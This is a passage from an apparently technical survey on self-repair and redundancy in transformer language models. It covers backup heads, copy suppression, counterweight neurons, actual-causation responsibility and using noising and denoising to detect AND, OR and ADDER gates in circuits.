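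Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, have since compared compensation across model sizes by running the indirect-object task on six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they removed enough of the heads that copy the answer from the prompt to eliminate about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then repeated the removal while holding the main backup heads at their normal outputs.

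| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backups held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

A negative fall means the logit difference rose. The three smallest models recovered the whole loss, while the largest recovered only about a third of it. Yet holding the backups fixed made the outcome worse at every size, so even the large models have working backups. A single head accounted for at least 90% of the helpful response in the 1-billion-parameter model, but it took 34 heads to reach that share in the largest model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that when so many heads respond, some of the heads' changes may cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

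Takeover can also completely fail to preserve accuracy. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) masked the heads that were fetching information from the prompt. Other heads began fetching it instead, but accuracy still fell from 100% to 0% by the time 20 heads were masked.

### Comparing a head's effect before and after a removal

Wang and colleagues found the backups by measuring how strongly each head favoured the right name over the wrong one, which requires knowing both names. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes a search that doesn't need the answers. The researcher supplies a set of primary heads, S, and the method looks for heads that matter more once S is gone. For each candidate head u, it takes four steps:

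1. Remove u from the intact model and record the change in the logits, δ(u) = z₀ − z(u), where z₀ is the intact model's logits.
2. Remove S, then remove u as well, and record the further change, δ(u|S) = z(S) − z(S and u).
3. Convert each change into a single size, E.
4. Subtract to get the score, E(δ(u|S)) − E(δ(u)).

E is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability under the intact model and averaged over prompts. If every logit rises by the same amount, the model's probabilities don't change and E is 0.

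A dormant backup gets a high score because its effect is small at first and large after the removal. An irrelevant head scores near 0 because it has little effect either time, and a head that matters equally in both conditions scores 0. With three name-movers in S, GPT-2 has 141 candidate heads, so the method requires evaluating 284 versions of the model, including the intact one and the one with only S removed. The difference between δ(u|S) and δ(u) is the sum of every interaction between u and the removed heads, so it doesn't measure each interaction separately.

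### A backup that intact-model scores can't detect

The paper proves that scores taken one head at a time on the intact model can miss a backup completely. Suppose q is 1 while the primary heads are present and 0 once someone removes them. A backup b and an irrelevant head n both have activation 1, and the logits are

z = z_base + [q + (1 − q)b]w,

where w is a push towards the right answer and z_base is everything else. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Removing b therefore changes nothing, and a slight change in b changes nothing either. The same is true of n, which doesn't appear in the formula. Any score calculated only from a head's activation, its gradient and its single-ablation effect must give b and n the same value.

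Once q is 0, the bracket equals b. Removing b now loses w, while removing n still has no effect, so conditional co-ablation gives b a positive score and n a score of 0.

This shows that such a backup can exist, but real backups may not be as well hidden. It also leaves out other evidence from the intact model, such as where a head attends and whether it tends to be active when the primary heads are.

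### Tests on the documented backups

In the paper's GPT-2 tests, removing the three name-movers lowered the average logit difference by only 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. Wang and colleagues found a 5% fall, but the paper used zero ablation and a different set of prompts.

The main test measured how well different scores rank the eight documented backups above the other heads. It used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

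| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name-movers, with no subtraction | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with matched but wrong primary heads | about 0.40 |
| Activity that rises and falls with the name-movers', in the intact model | 0.93 |
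| Attention to the right name, in the intact model | 0.96 |

The researchers chose the deliberately wrong primary heads from 5,000 random trios, keeping the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall change in output. These trios did not reveal the backups, so the method must depend on which heads are missing and not only on how badly the model is disturbed.

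The last two rows show that real backups differ from other heads even in the intact model, giving 19% of their attention to the right name compared with 3% for other heads. Someone who already knows how name-movers work can therefore find the backups without removing any heads. Conditional co-ablation is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, although someone still has to specify the primary heads.

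Despite conditional co-ablation's AUC of 0.941, its top eight heads include only four of the documented backups, and its top 20 include about six. The list of documented backups also favours the method, because Wang and colleagues drew it up by removing the same three name-movers. The researchers therefore built a second list of five weak name-copying heads using only measurements from the intact model. Three of these were on the original list. Conditional co-ablation recovered the five with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation, so the result doesn't depend on how Wang and colleagues made their list.

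### Freezing the backups and completing the circuit

A high score shows that a head matters more after the removal, but not that its response preserves the answer. To test this, the researchers removed the name-movers and froze eight other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads couldn't respond to the removal. Freezing the documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the method's eight highest-scoring heads lowered it by 0.90, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, though this varied widely.

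The size of the loss alone doesn't identify backups. Freezing the eight heads with the highest gradient-based scores in the intact model caused a loss of 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup. The test shows that a group's response matters, but not whether the group copies names.

The paper also tested whether the method can complete a circuit that lacks backups. It removed the name-movers from both the full model and the circuit, compared how far the logit difference fell in each, and called the gap incompleteness. The gap was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.24 with the method's top eight heads added, and 0.50 with eight random heads added instead. For the circuit with the documented backups, it was 0.30. This test is much easier than Wang and colleagues' search for the worst group because it removes only one group.

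A low gap can also come from the wrong heads. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without the subtraction, gave a lower gap of 0.18 but an AUC of only 0.758. The researchers therefore checked whether removing the name-movers along with the method's top eight heads had the same effect as removing them along with the documented backups. The two logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, compared with 1.24 for random heads. The researchers call this a close match, but 0.99 is large given that removing the name-movers and documented backups lowers the logit difference by only 1.30.

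### Other mechanisms and models

To test the method more widely in GPT-2, the researchers removed four kinds of primary head in turn: name-movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads. They used three prompt formats for each kind, for a total of 12 tests. After each removal, they froze each remaining head individually to measure how much it contributed to the repair. The method's ranking agreed with this measure in 11 of the 12 tests, but only weakly. The average rank correlation was 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0.20 for name-movers and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads.

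They also tested eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The task was to continue a random sequence of tokens on its second appearance, which relies on induction heads. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads, along with ten heads chosen by the method. This did between 1.9 and 22.5 times as much damage as removing the same four along with ten random heads.

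However, random heads are a weak comparison. On three of the eight models, removing ten heads chosen by single ablation in the intact model did more damage than removing the heads the method chose, and the best gradient-based score did slightly better than the method on average across model families. The test also counts damage from removing heads that were important from the start. It therefore shows that the method finds important heads in many models, but not that those heads are dormant backups.

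### What caused the answer and what would have caused it

McGrath and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether the layer that produces an output in the intact network is responsible for it, or the components that compensate after an ablation. They suggested that Halpern's work on actual causation might help. It does, because it separates two questions that the word "responsible" can cover.

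In the earlier network with a primary head P and a silent backup B, P has responsibility 1 for the actual answer if the researcher may freeze B, and B has 0. But B explains why the model would still answer "Rome" without P. Once someone removes P, B is active and the answer depends on it, so B has responsibility 1 under the same definition.

A report on B should therefore give two figures, 0 for its part in the actual answer and 1 for its standby capacity. The actual causes are enough to explain why the model gave an answer, but someone trying to remove a behaviour also needs to know the standby components, because the behaviour can continue after everything that normally causes it is removed.

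Removing P is not a cause of the model's answer. Mueller retells a story from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck and ducking saved him, but the boulder didn't cause his survival. Similarly, removing P activates B, and B produces the answer, but the model would have given the same answer with P in place.

"Dormant" also needs a careful definition, because the backup in the paper's proof has activation 1 even in the intact model. By our calculation, b has responsibility 0 if the causal model includes a separate variable for its contribution, (1 − q)b, and 1/2 if it doesn't. The early stage of the backup in the earlier network also has responsibility 1/2. So a head counts as dormant only if it contributes nothing to the intact model's output; it isn't enough that removing the head changes nothing.

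### Are GPT-2's backups really dormant?

By that standard, GPT-2's eight documented backup heads are only partly dormant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that in the intact model, they directly add 0.57 to the logit difference, while the three name-mover heads add 2.52. Removing only the backups lowers the logit difference by 0.30, slightly more than removing only the name-movers does.

The backups' response grew steadily as the researchers turned the name-movers down in steps of a quarter. Even after full removal, the size of the backups' outputs had grown by only 15% on average. Head 10.6 is typical. In the intact model, it gives 29% of its attention to the right name and directly adds 0.07 to the logit difference. This direct contribution rises to 0.21 after the name-movers are removed.

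The published figures suggest that just over half of what the backups contribute after the name-movers are removed is new. With the name-movers gone, the logit difference is 2.29 if the backups respond freely, 1.72 if they are held at their normal outputs and 1.27 if they are removed too. The backups therefore contribute 1.02 to the logit difference in the damaged model, with about 0.45 coming from what they were already doing and 0.57 from their response to the damage. If they had been fully dormant before, the whole 1.02 would come from their response.

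This changes their degree of responsibility. In the table, we treat the name-movers as one component and the backups as another, and let the rest of the model respond normally. We count changes as Chockler and Halpern do, so freezing a component at its actual value does not add to the count. The outcome is that the average logit difference stays at or above a threshold.

| Threshold | Name-movers | Backups | Pattern |
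|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 1 | 1 | Each group is needed |
| 2.0 | 1 | 0 | Preemption |
| 1.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Overdetermination |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | Neither group is needed |

With the threshold at 2.4, removing either group is enough to miss it. At 2.0, the backups can replace the name-movers only by doing more than usual, so their normal activity isn't a cause. At 1.5, the backups' normal activity is enough without the name-movers, so the two groups overdetermine the outcome. If the backups were fully dormant, holding them at their normal outputs would be the same as removing them, and the table would show no overdetermination. These values are averages, and individual prompts may follow different patterns.

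Describing GPT-2's backups as preemption is therefore too simple. They also aren't the only reason the model can still answer correctly. With all 11 heads removed, the right name still leads by 1.27 on average, and the model gets 71% of the prompts right. The other 133 heads also compensate. Together they directly lower the logit difference by 0.77 in the intact model but raise it by 0.39 once the name-movers are gone. This change of about 1.17 is slightly larger than the backups' own increase of 1.11. Some of it may come from heads that normally lower the logit difference and now lower it less. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair consists of such standing opposition to the right name.

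## Whether compensation is switched on by ablation or present all along

If removing a head reduces the model's performance by less than the head was contributing, something later in the network has made up part of the difference. One explanation is that an inactive component became active because the head was gone. The other is that a later component had been cancelling part of the head's effect all along, and stopped when that effect disappeared.

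Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a simple example of compensation through a mechanism that is present all along. A component P adds x to a logit, and a later component N, which responds to P, subtracts 0.7x. Ablating P also ends N's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A dormant backup that began adding 0.7x when P was ablated would produce the same fall.

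The next table shows three hypothetical components that could follow P. P normally adds 4 to the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris", and the researcher removes P's signal in two equal steps.

| Later component | Contribution with P at full strength | With P at half strength | With P's signal gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup that switches on | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Backup that rises gradually | 0 | 1 | 2 |
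| Standing opponent | −2 | −1 | 0 |

In each case, the component's contribution rises by 2 when P is removed, so the logit difference falls by 2 instead of 4. The standing opponent can be identified in the intact run because its contribution there is negative. The two backups differ only when P is at half strength, which an ordinary ablation does not test.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains how GPT-2's head 10.7, one of the two negative name-movers in the indirect-object circuit, counteracts earlier layers' predictions even when nothing has been ablated. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The head does this on ordinary text too. When the researchers kept only this behaviour and removed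 everything else the head does, they preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

In the indirect-object task, the name-movers predict "Mary", a name already in the sentence, so head 10.7 suppresses it. Removing the name-movers leaves less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues compared each later component's direct contribution before and after this removal, and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise. Backup heads, which had not been strongly negative beforehand, also contributed through a different mechanism, so reduced suppression explained only part of the compensation, even in this small circuit.

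### Layer normalization and opposing neurons

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several models on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the head's direct contribution to the correct word's logit minus the drop in that logit when the head was removed. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in every model family they tested, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. They doubted that any single mechanism could explain it.

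Some of this repair needs no other head or neuron to respond. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, a step called layer normalization. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every remaining contribution. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, the logit changes by

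(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and ablation shrinks the divisor by about 2%, so that S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.30 and the lost contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, less than half of what the head contributed.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The amount depends on the ablation method. On the tokens where one Pythia head mattered most, zero ablation reduced the divisor used in rescaling every time, mean ablation 98.75% of the time and resample ablation 90.66% of the time.

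Rescaling multiplies all the contributions by the same positive number. It can therefore increase any lead "Rome" still has, but it can't make "Rome" the top answer again once another word has a higher logit, ignoring any fixed bias in the logits. So rescaling matters for outcomes such as "the logit difference is at least 4", but hardly at all for "the model answers Rome".

Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that normally oppose a head and do so less after the head is removed. A few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation. For one head in Llama-7B, the top neuron compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons that compensated most varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens.

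The same paper argues speculatively that some components do switch on after ablation. Several heads may be able to do the same task, and the earliest one may write a signal that the task is done. If that head is ablated, a signal that the task still needs doing remains in the residual stream, and a later head responds to it. In support, Rushing and Nanda gave GPT-2's backup name-movers the input that the name-movers normally read, and the backups began copying names. But induction heads, for instance, don't seem to have backups of this kind, so the idea can't apply to every component.

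### Layers that reverse the previous layer

Opposition is also common in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly undid what the previous one had written. Layers further apart did not. The models learn this behaviour. In OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%.

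To test whether each layer was responding to the one before it, the researchers scaled the earlier layer's output from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer opposed that output almost in proportion to its size. When they removed the output completely, the next layer instead wrote in the direction of the missing output, most strongly in early layers. Researchers who compared only the intact and ablated runs could have mistaken this change for a backup switching on.

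The results concern the direction of a layer's output, not its effect on the model's answer. Complete removal also creates a state that ordinary text doesn't produce, and Patrawala and colleagues accept that some other kind of self-repair could explain the boost. The mechanism also can't explain GPT-2's backup heads, because GPT-2 belongs to one of the two model families that lack it.

### Ablation as a dose

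Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of an ablation and measured its effect on the answer. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, they identified one or two neurons as the core of the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement reduced the model's margin for the right verdict by 53% to 57%.

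They describe every change to a core neuron as a dose, λ. At +1 the neuron has its normal activation, and at −1 it has its activation from the partner statement, which signals the opposite verdict. At 0 it is halfway between and favours neither. If a is the normal activation and m is the midpoint, setting the neuron to a value v gives a dose of

λ = (v − m)/(a − m).

Zero, mean and resample ablation each correspond to a dose on this scale, but the researcher doesn't choose the dose. For example, a hypothetical neuron might have activation 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so that m is 4. Zero ablation on the true statement is then a dose of −2, twice the full opposite signal. On the false statement it is a dose of +2, which strengthens the normal signal. Zeroing this neuron therefore doesn't remove its information on either prompt.

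Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference set is balanced, but doses for individual pairs in the study reached a magnitude of 5.1. Resample ablation from a balanced set of true and false statements usually gives a dose near +1 or −1, so it either changes the signal little or reverses it.

### The response of later components

For the later components, the researchers searched the weights for units that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". Most were single neurons, and the rest were directions within the output of a head or an MLP layer. They measured each one's contribution with one intervention nested inside another:

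1. Set the core to dose λ, run the original statement and record the margin for the right verdict.
2. Run the partner statement with its core at the same dose on its own scale, and save the later component's activation.
3. Run the original statement again with the core still at λ, but give the later component the saved activation.
4. Subtract the new margin from the first one to get the component's contribution, E(λ).

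A negative E means the component opposes the right verdict at that dose. Because everything after the component recomputes, E includes its indirect effects. The contributions roughly followed a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the component's contribution when the core favours neither verdict, and γ measures its response to the core. The paper calls a component with negative γ a counterweight and one with positive γ a relay.

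One counterweight is a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma that promotes "wrong". Its contribution, summed over a true statement and its false partner, is −2.1 at dose +1 and +1.1 at dose −1. The neuron pushes against the core throughout. It appears to help the model at −1 because the core favours the incorrect verdict there, so pushing against the core supports the correct one.

Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. These were 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. At these new doses, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation (R²), depending on the model, and the typical error was 9% of a component's range. If most components had stayed flat and then suddenly switched on, straight lines would have predicted these points poorly.

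The test behind the figure of 68 checks only whether a component responds to the core, not whether the response is linear. A curve through the same three doses predicted the half doses better than the line did, so the experiment supports a smooth and nearly proportional response.

Two further results suggest that this response exists before any ablation. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to respond more strongly, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The same counterweights also appeared in versions of the models without instruction tuning. Layer normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three counterweights the researchers checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because replacing one activation with another doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting one does.

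The study covers only one main task with a one-word answer, and its search favoured components with an obvious connection to truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 can't be used to estimate how common counterweights are in general. The linear law holds only between −1 and +1, the range of activations that the paired statements produce, and most responses level off outside it. Ahmad and colleagues also say their results do not rule out a component that is unaffected by the core in the intact model and activates only after an ablation.

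### GPT-2's backup heads on the dose scale

The same paper applies the method to GPT-2's indirect-object circuit. The core was two of the three name-movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, and the partner prompt swapped the two names. Ten other heads in the published circuit come late enough to respond. Seven of them followed the law, all as counterweights, and these included five of the seven heads that the paper classes as backups. Head 10.7, the copy suppressor, had a slope of −0.89, seven times the magnitude of the next largest slope.

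The response of head 11.10, the other negative name-mover, fell and then rose, so it did not seem to follow the law. But 11.10 depended on the core largely through head 10.7, and when the researchers controlled 10.7 along with the core, the response of 11.10 became almost linear.

This supports gradual compensation in GPT-2, but head 10.6 fits less well. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, it is one of the eight documented backups that together compensate for the removal of all three name-movers, yet its slope on the dose scale is too small to distinguish from zero. One of several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. The dose experiment exchanges the names, which changes the name that the name-movers copy, whereas zeroing the heads stops them copying any name. If 10.6 responds to the absence of a copied name, the dose experiment would miss that response.

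Gupta and colleagues found both kinds of compensation in a single model, Pythia 410M. They removed ten heads that copy the answer from the prompt, one at a time. Copy suppression fell almost to zero while the backups contributed more. In a second experiment, they removed the copying heads' output only from the direct input to selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads suppressed the answer less, but the backups barely responded. The loss must therefore affect the backups by a less direct route, and the release of copy suppression can't be the whole explanation.

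### Which kinds of compensation are preemption

When P is removed, the standing opponent in the opening table only stops suppressing "Rome". If the model still outputs "Rome", other components have produced it, so the opponent is not a preempted backup.

A counterweight can be a preempted backup. The backup that rises gradually has an own value of 2 and a γ of −2, so it is a counterweight under Ahmad and colleagues' definition, but it contributes nothing in the intact run and would support "Rome" without P. A neuron in layer 24 of Mistral nearly fits this pattern. Its own value is 0.095 and its γ is −0.093, so by our calculation it contributes 0.002 at the normal dose and 0.095 at dose 0.

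A smooth response rules out a sudden switch but not preemption. Preemption depends on the component's own value, which is its contribution once the core's signal has gone. In each of the four models, the strongest counterweight has a negative own value. It still opposes the right verdict at dose 0, so when it loses the core's signal it opposes that verdict less, rather than taking over the core's role.

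### Responsibility at two doses

The strength of the "off" value can also change a component's degree of responsibility. In another invented network, P adds 4λ to the logit difference, a counterweight N adds −2λ, and a separate head Q adds 1. The model answers "Rome" if the total is above 0.

| Dose of P | P adds | N adds | Total with Q | Total without Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (normal) | 4 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
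| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (tie) |
| −1 | −4 | 2 | −1 | −2 |

We let N respond normally and count only changes to P and Q. If "off" means dose 0, the network still outputs "Rome" when P or Q alone is off, but not when both are, so each has responsibility 1/2. If "off" means dose −1, turning off P alone is enough to stop the network from outputting "Rome". P then has responsibility 1 and Q has 0, although the network and the prompt are the same.

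The published figures show a similar change. In all four of Ahmad and colleagues' models, the average verdict was still right with the core at −1 but not at −3, the next dose they tried. If we treat the core as one component and apply the definition to these averages, its responsibility is at most 1/2 at the first dose and 1 at the second. The value at −3 deserves less weight because it requires activations well outside the range that the statements produce.

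The result changes again if a researcher sets P to dose 0 but freezes N at −2. The total is then −1, "Rome" loses, and P has responsibility 1 even at dose 0. But the frozen counterweight still opposes a signal that is no longer there, like the assassin's poison without the bodyguard's antidote. If N never opposes "Rome" without P's signal, the rule that allows only naturally occurring combinations excludes this setting, and P's responsibility at dose 0 stays at 1/2.

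Measuring P's direct effect has the same problem, because it freezes every later component. At dose 0 the measured effect is the full 4 points, although the network loses only 2 when N can respond. Anyone reporting a responsibility value for a component with counterweights should therefore state the dose and which later components could respond.

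## Detecting redundant components by removing and restoring activations

Noising and denoising, the two directions of activation patching, miss different components, so using both can reveal redundancy that ablation alone would hide.

Suppose heads A and B each output 1 on the Colosseum prompt and 0 on the Louvre prompt, and the model answers "Rome" when a later neuron, C, is on. In one network, C turns on only if both heads output 1 (an AND gate). In another, it turns on if either head does (an OR gate). Noising A means setting its output to its Louvre value during the Colosseum run, and denoising A means setting its output to its Colosseum value during the Louvre run.

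| Run | A | B | C in the AND network | C in the OR network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum prompt, untouched | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Louvre prompt, untouched | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoise B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the AND network, noising either head loses "Rome", but denoising only one restores nothing, so noising finds both heads and denoising finds neither. In the OR network, noising only one head changes nothing, but denoising either one restores "Rome", so only denoising finds them. Both methods find C. Heimersheim and Nanda, who made this comparison in 2024, add that real transformers can contain both structures, since a later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND gate and redundant backup heads behave like an OR gate.

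A successful denoising test is easy to overinterpret. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to predict "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize" because its saved activation already includes the information the head copied, but the neuron still needs the head in an ordinary run. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against calling a successfully patched component "the mechanism", since other pathways may be equally sufficient, and recommends testing in both directions. Mueller extends this advice to cases without paired prompts, where the researcher ablates a component when it is active, forces it on when it is inactive, and counts it as a cause if either change affects the behaviour.

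### Why a small circuit drops redundant branches

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) build these ideas into circuit discovery, the automated search for circuits. The search treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. The paper also adds the ADDER gate to the AND and OR gates. In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes its own amount to the receiver. Noising and denoising both find ADDER edges.

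Most search methods are designed to find a small, faithful circuit, one that reproduces the model's output while every edge outside it carries corrupted activations. One branch of an OR gate is enough to keep the gate on, so adding a second branch makes the circuit larger without making it more faithful. The smallest fully faithful circuit therefore contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and only one edge from each OR gate.

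Completeness requires a different test. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the results. Chen and colleagues instead removed the whole circuit from the model and measured how far performance fell. If the circuit contains only one branch of an OR gate, the other branch stays in the model and keeps the gate on. But this test can also miss edges, because removing one input is enough to disable an AND gate. The smallest circuit that does well on this test has every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate.

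Chen and colleagues examined three kinds of search, all of which normally use noising:

- ACDC removes edges in turn and leaves out any whose removal hardly matters. In an OR gate it drops the first branch, finds that the second has become essential, and keeps it.
- Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep while penalising the size of the circuit. It also keeps one branch.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each edge's effect from a gradient while all the other edges are intact. It finds neither branch.

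They confirmed this in a toy transformer with two heads that each output 1. Its OR gate computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the sum of the heads' outputs and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. With both heads on, x is 2 and the function is flat, so the gradient is zero. With both off, the gradient is 1, so EAP with denoising finds both heads.

To sort the edges of a real model, the researcher runs the search once with noising and once with denoising. Edges that only noising finds count as AND, edges that only denoising finds count as OR, and edges that both find count as ADDER. The sorting goes wrong if the two circuits differ in size. A much larger noising circuit will include weak ADDER edges that the smaller denoising circuit leaves out, and the method will label them AND. A much larger denoising circuit produces false OR edges in the same way.

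Chen and colleagues compared a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges, and judged the mismatch acceptable when the sizes were about equal. They assumed equal sizes from then on. Because both circuits contain the ADDER edges, equal sizes require equal numbers of AND and OR edges. The method therefore can't establish which kind of gate is more common, although it should.

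### Tests of the gates in GPT-2

To check the labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges of the same type from a receiving component in GPT-2 small and measured the change in KL divergence. They repeated this 30 times for each receiver on the indirect-object task. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this only weakly confirms the label, because the method labels an edge OR partly because noising does not detect it. KL divergence can also fail to show additive contributions while the model is nearly certain, so some of these OR edges may be ADDER edges.

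The completeness test covered three tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Two of the tasks were completing a range of years with a later year and choosing the right reflexive pronoun, such as "themselves" after "Many girls insulted". Removing a circuit found with both noising and denoising did more damage than removing one of the same size found with noising alone. The gap was widest for EAP, which misses OR edges entirely when it uses only noising.

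Adding denoising also made the results more repeatable. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. For indirect-object circuits of 1,000 edges extracted with ACDC, pairs found by noising alone disagreed on 22 more edges than pairs found by combining noising and denoising. The difference was 5 edges with EAP and 90 with Edge Pruning. This fits the theory that noising keeps an arbitrary branch of each OR gate. But for Edge Pruning, the combined method averages two separately learned sets of scores, which would reduce random variation even in a model without OR gates.

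Wang and colleagues had already worked out the functions of the components, so these functions provide more independent support. In the circuits that ACDC found for the indirect-object task, OR gates almost always joined components with the same function. For example, several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head, and several S-inhibition heads feed one backup name-mover. AND gates usually joined components with different functions, as when an induction head depends on both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. The three name-movers' contributions to the output formed an ADDER gate.

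Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their combined circuits are not significantly more faithful than noising circuits, which makes a practical advantage hard to demonstrate. Their theory predicts this for ACDC and Edge Pruning, because a second OR branch can't improve faithfulness. They suggest that knowing the gates could still help when two tasks conflict. If one task needs an edge removed and another uses it as one branch of an OR gate, a researcher could remove the edge without harming the second task.

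### The contingency behind each test

Noising tests whether the answer depends on a component when everything else is on. This is the but-for test, so any component that passes has responsibility 1. In denoising, everything else is off. If there are n heads and restoring A alone brings back "Rome", the answer depends on A when the other n − 1 are off. Under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, A is then a cause with responsibility of at least 1/n, and its responsibility is higher if the answer also depends on A with fewer heads switched off.

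This translation assumes that switching between the two prompts changes only the heads under study. In a real model, the corrupted prompt also changes other components that the model may need to produce the answer, so a failed denoising test is weak evidence against a head. The modified definition excludes the contingency because the other heads were on in the actual run.

Suppose a behavior needs any t of n equal heads. Removing activations one head at a time (noising) detects these heads only if t = n, and restoring them one head at a time (denoising) detects them only if t = 1, so neither method works when 1 < t < n.

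### A two-out-of-three gate

The smallest such case has three heads, any two of which are enough to produce "Rome". If all three are on, removing one doesn't change the answer. If all three are off, restoring one isn't enough to bring the answer back. A researcher who ran both tests would therefore leave all three heads out of the circuit. Yet once any one head is off, the answer depends on each of the other two, so by our calculation each head has responsibility 1/2. Heads in a two-head OR gate also have responsibility 1/2, but denoising finds them because restoring either one is enough to produce the answer.

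Chen and colleagues state that AND, OR and ADDER gates can represent any circuit. This gate is logically equivalent to (A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C). But a researcher can test the inner AND gates only if the network has separate components for them, and it may not. Two neurons could compute the whole gate as ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2), where x is the number of active heads. This function is flat at both x = 0 and x = 3, so gradients taken at either end also miss the heads. Averaging the gradient over intermediate states would help, because the slope averages 1/3 as all three heads rise together from 0 to 1.

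Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied a real example in GPT-2. They removed three edges from the otherwise intact model and measured how often it still scored the right name above the wrong one in the indirect-object task. The edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output.

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
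|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Removing one edge, or restoring one when all three are missing, changes almost nothing. For every pair of edges, removing both causes an error on at least 68.4% of prompts, while removing each one alone causes errors on at most 0.3% of prompts in total. So on at least 68% of prompts, the model answers correctly after either removal alone but not after both, and each edge in the pair has responsibility 1/2 by our calculation. It is unclear why removing a second edge does so much more harm than removing the first, since the three edges are links in a single path, not parallel copies of one function.

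### Removing larger groups

Removing heads in pairs would reveal all three members of the two-out-of-three gate. In general, if t of n heads are needed, the researcher has to remove n − t + 1 heads at once, so removing pairs fails when two of four heads are needed. Because the number of groups grows quickly, an exhaustive test is practical only for a short list of candidates.

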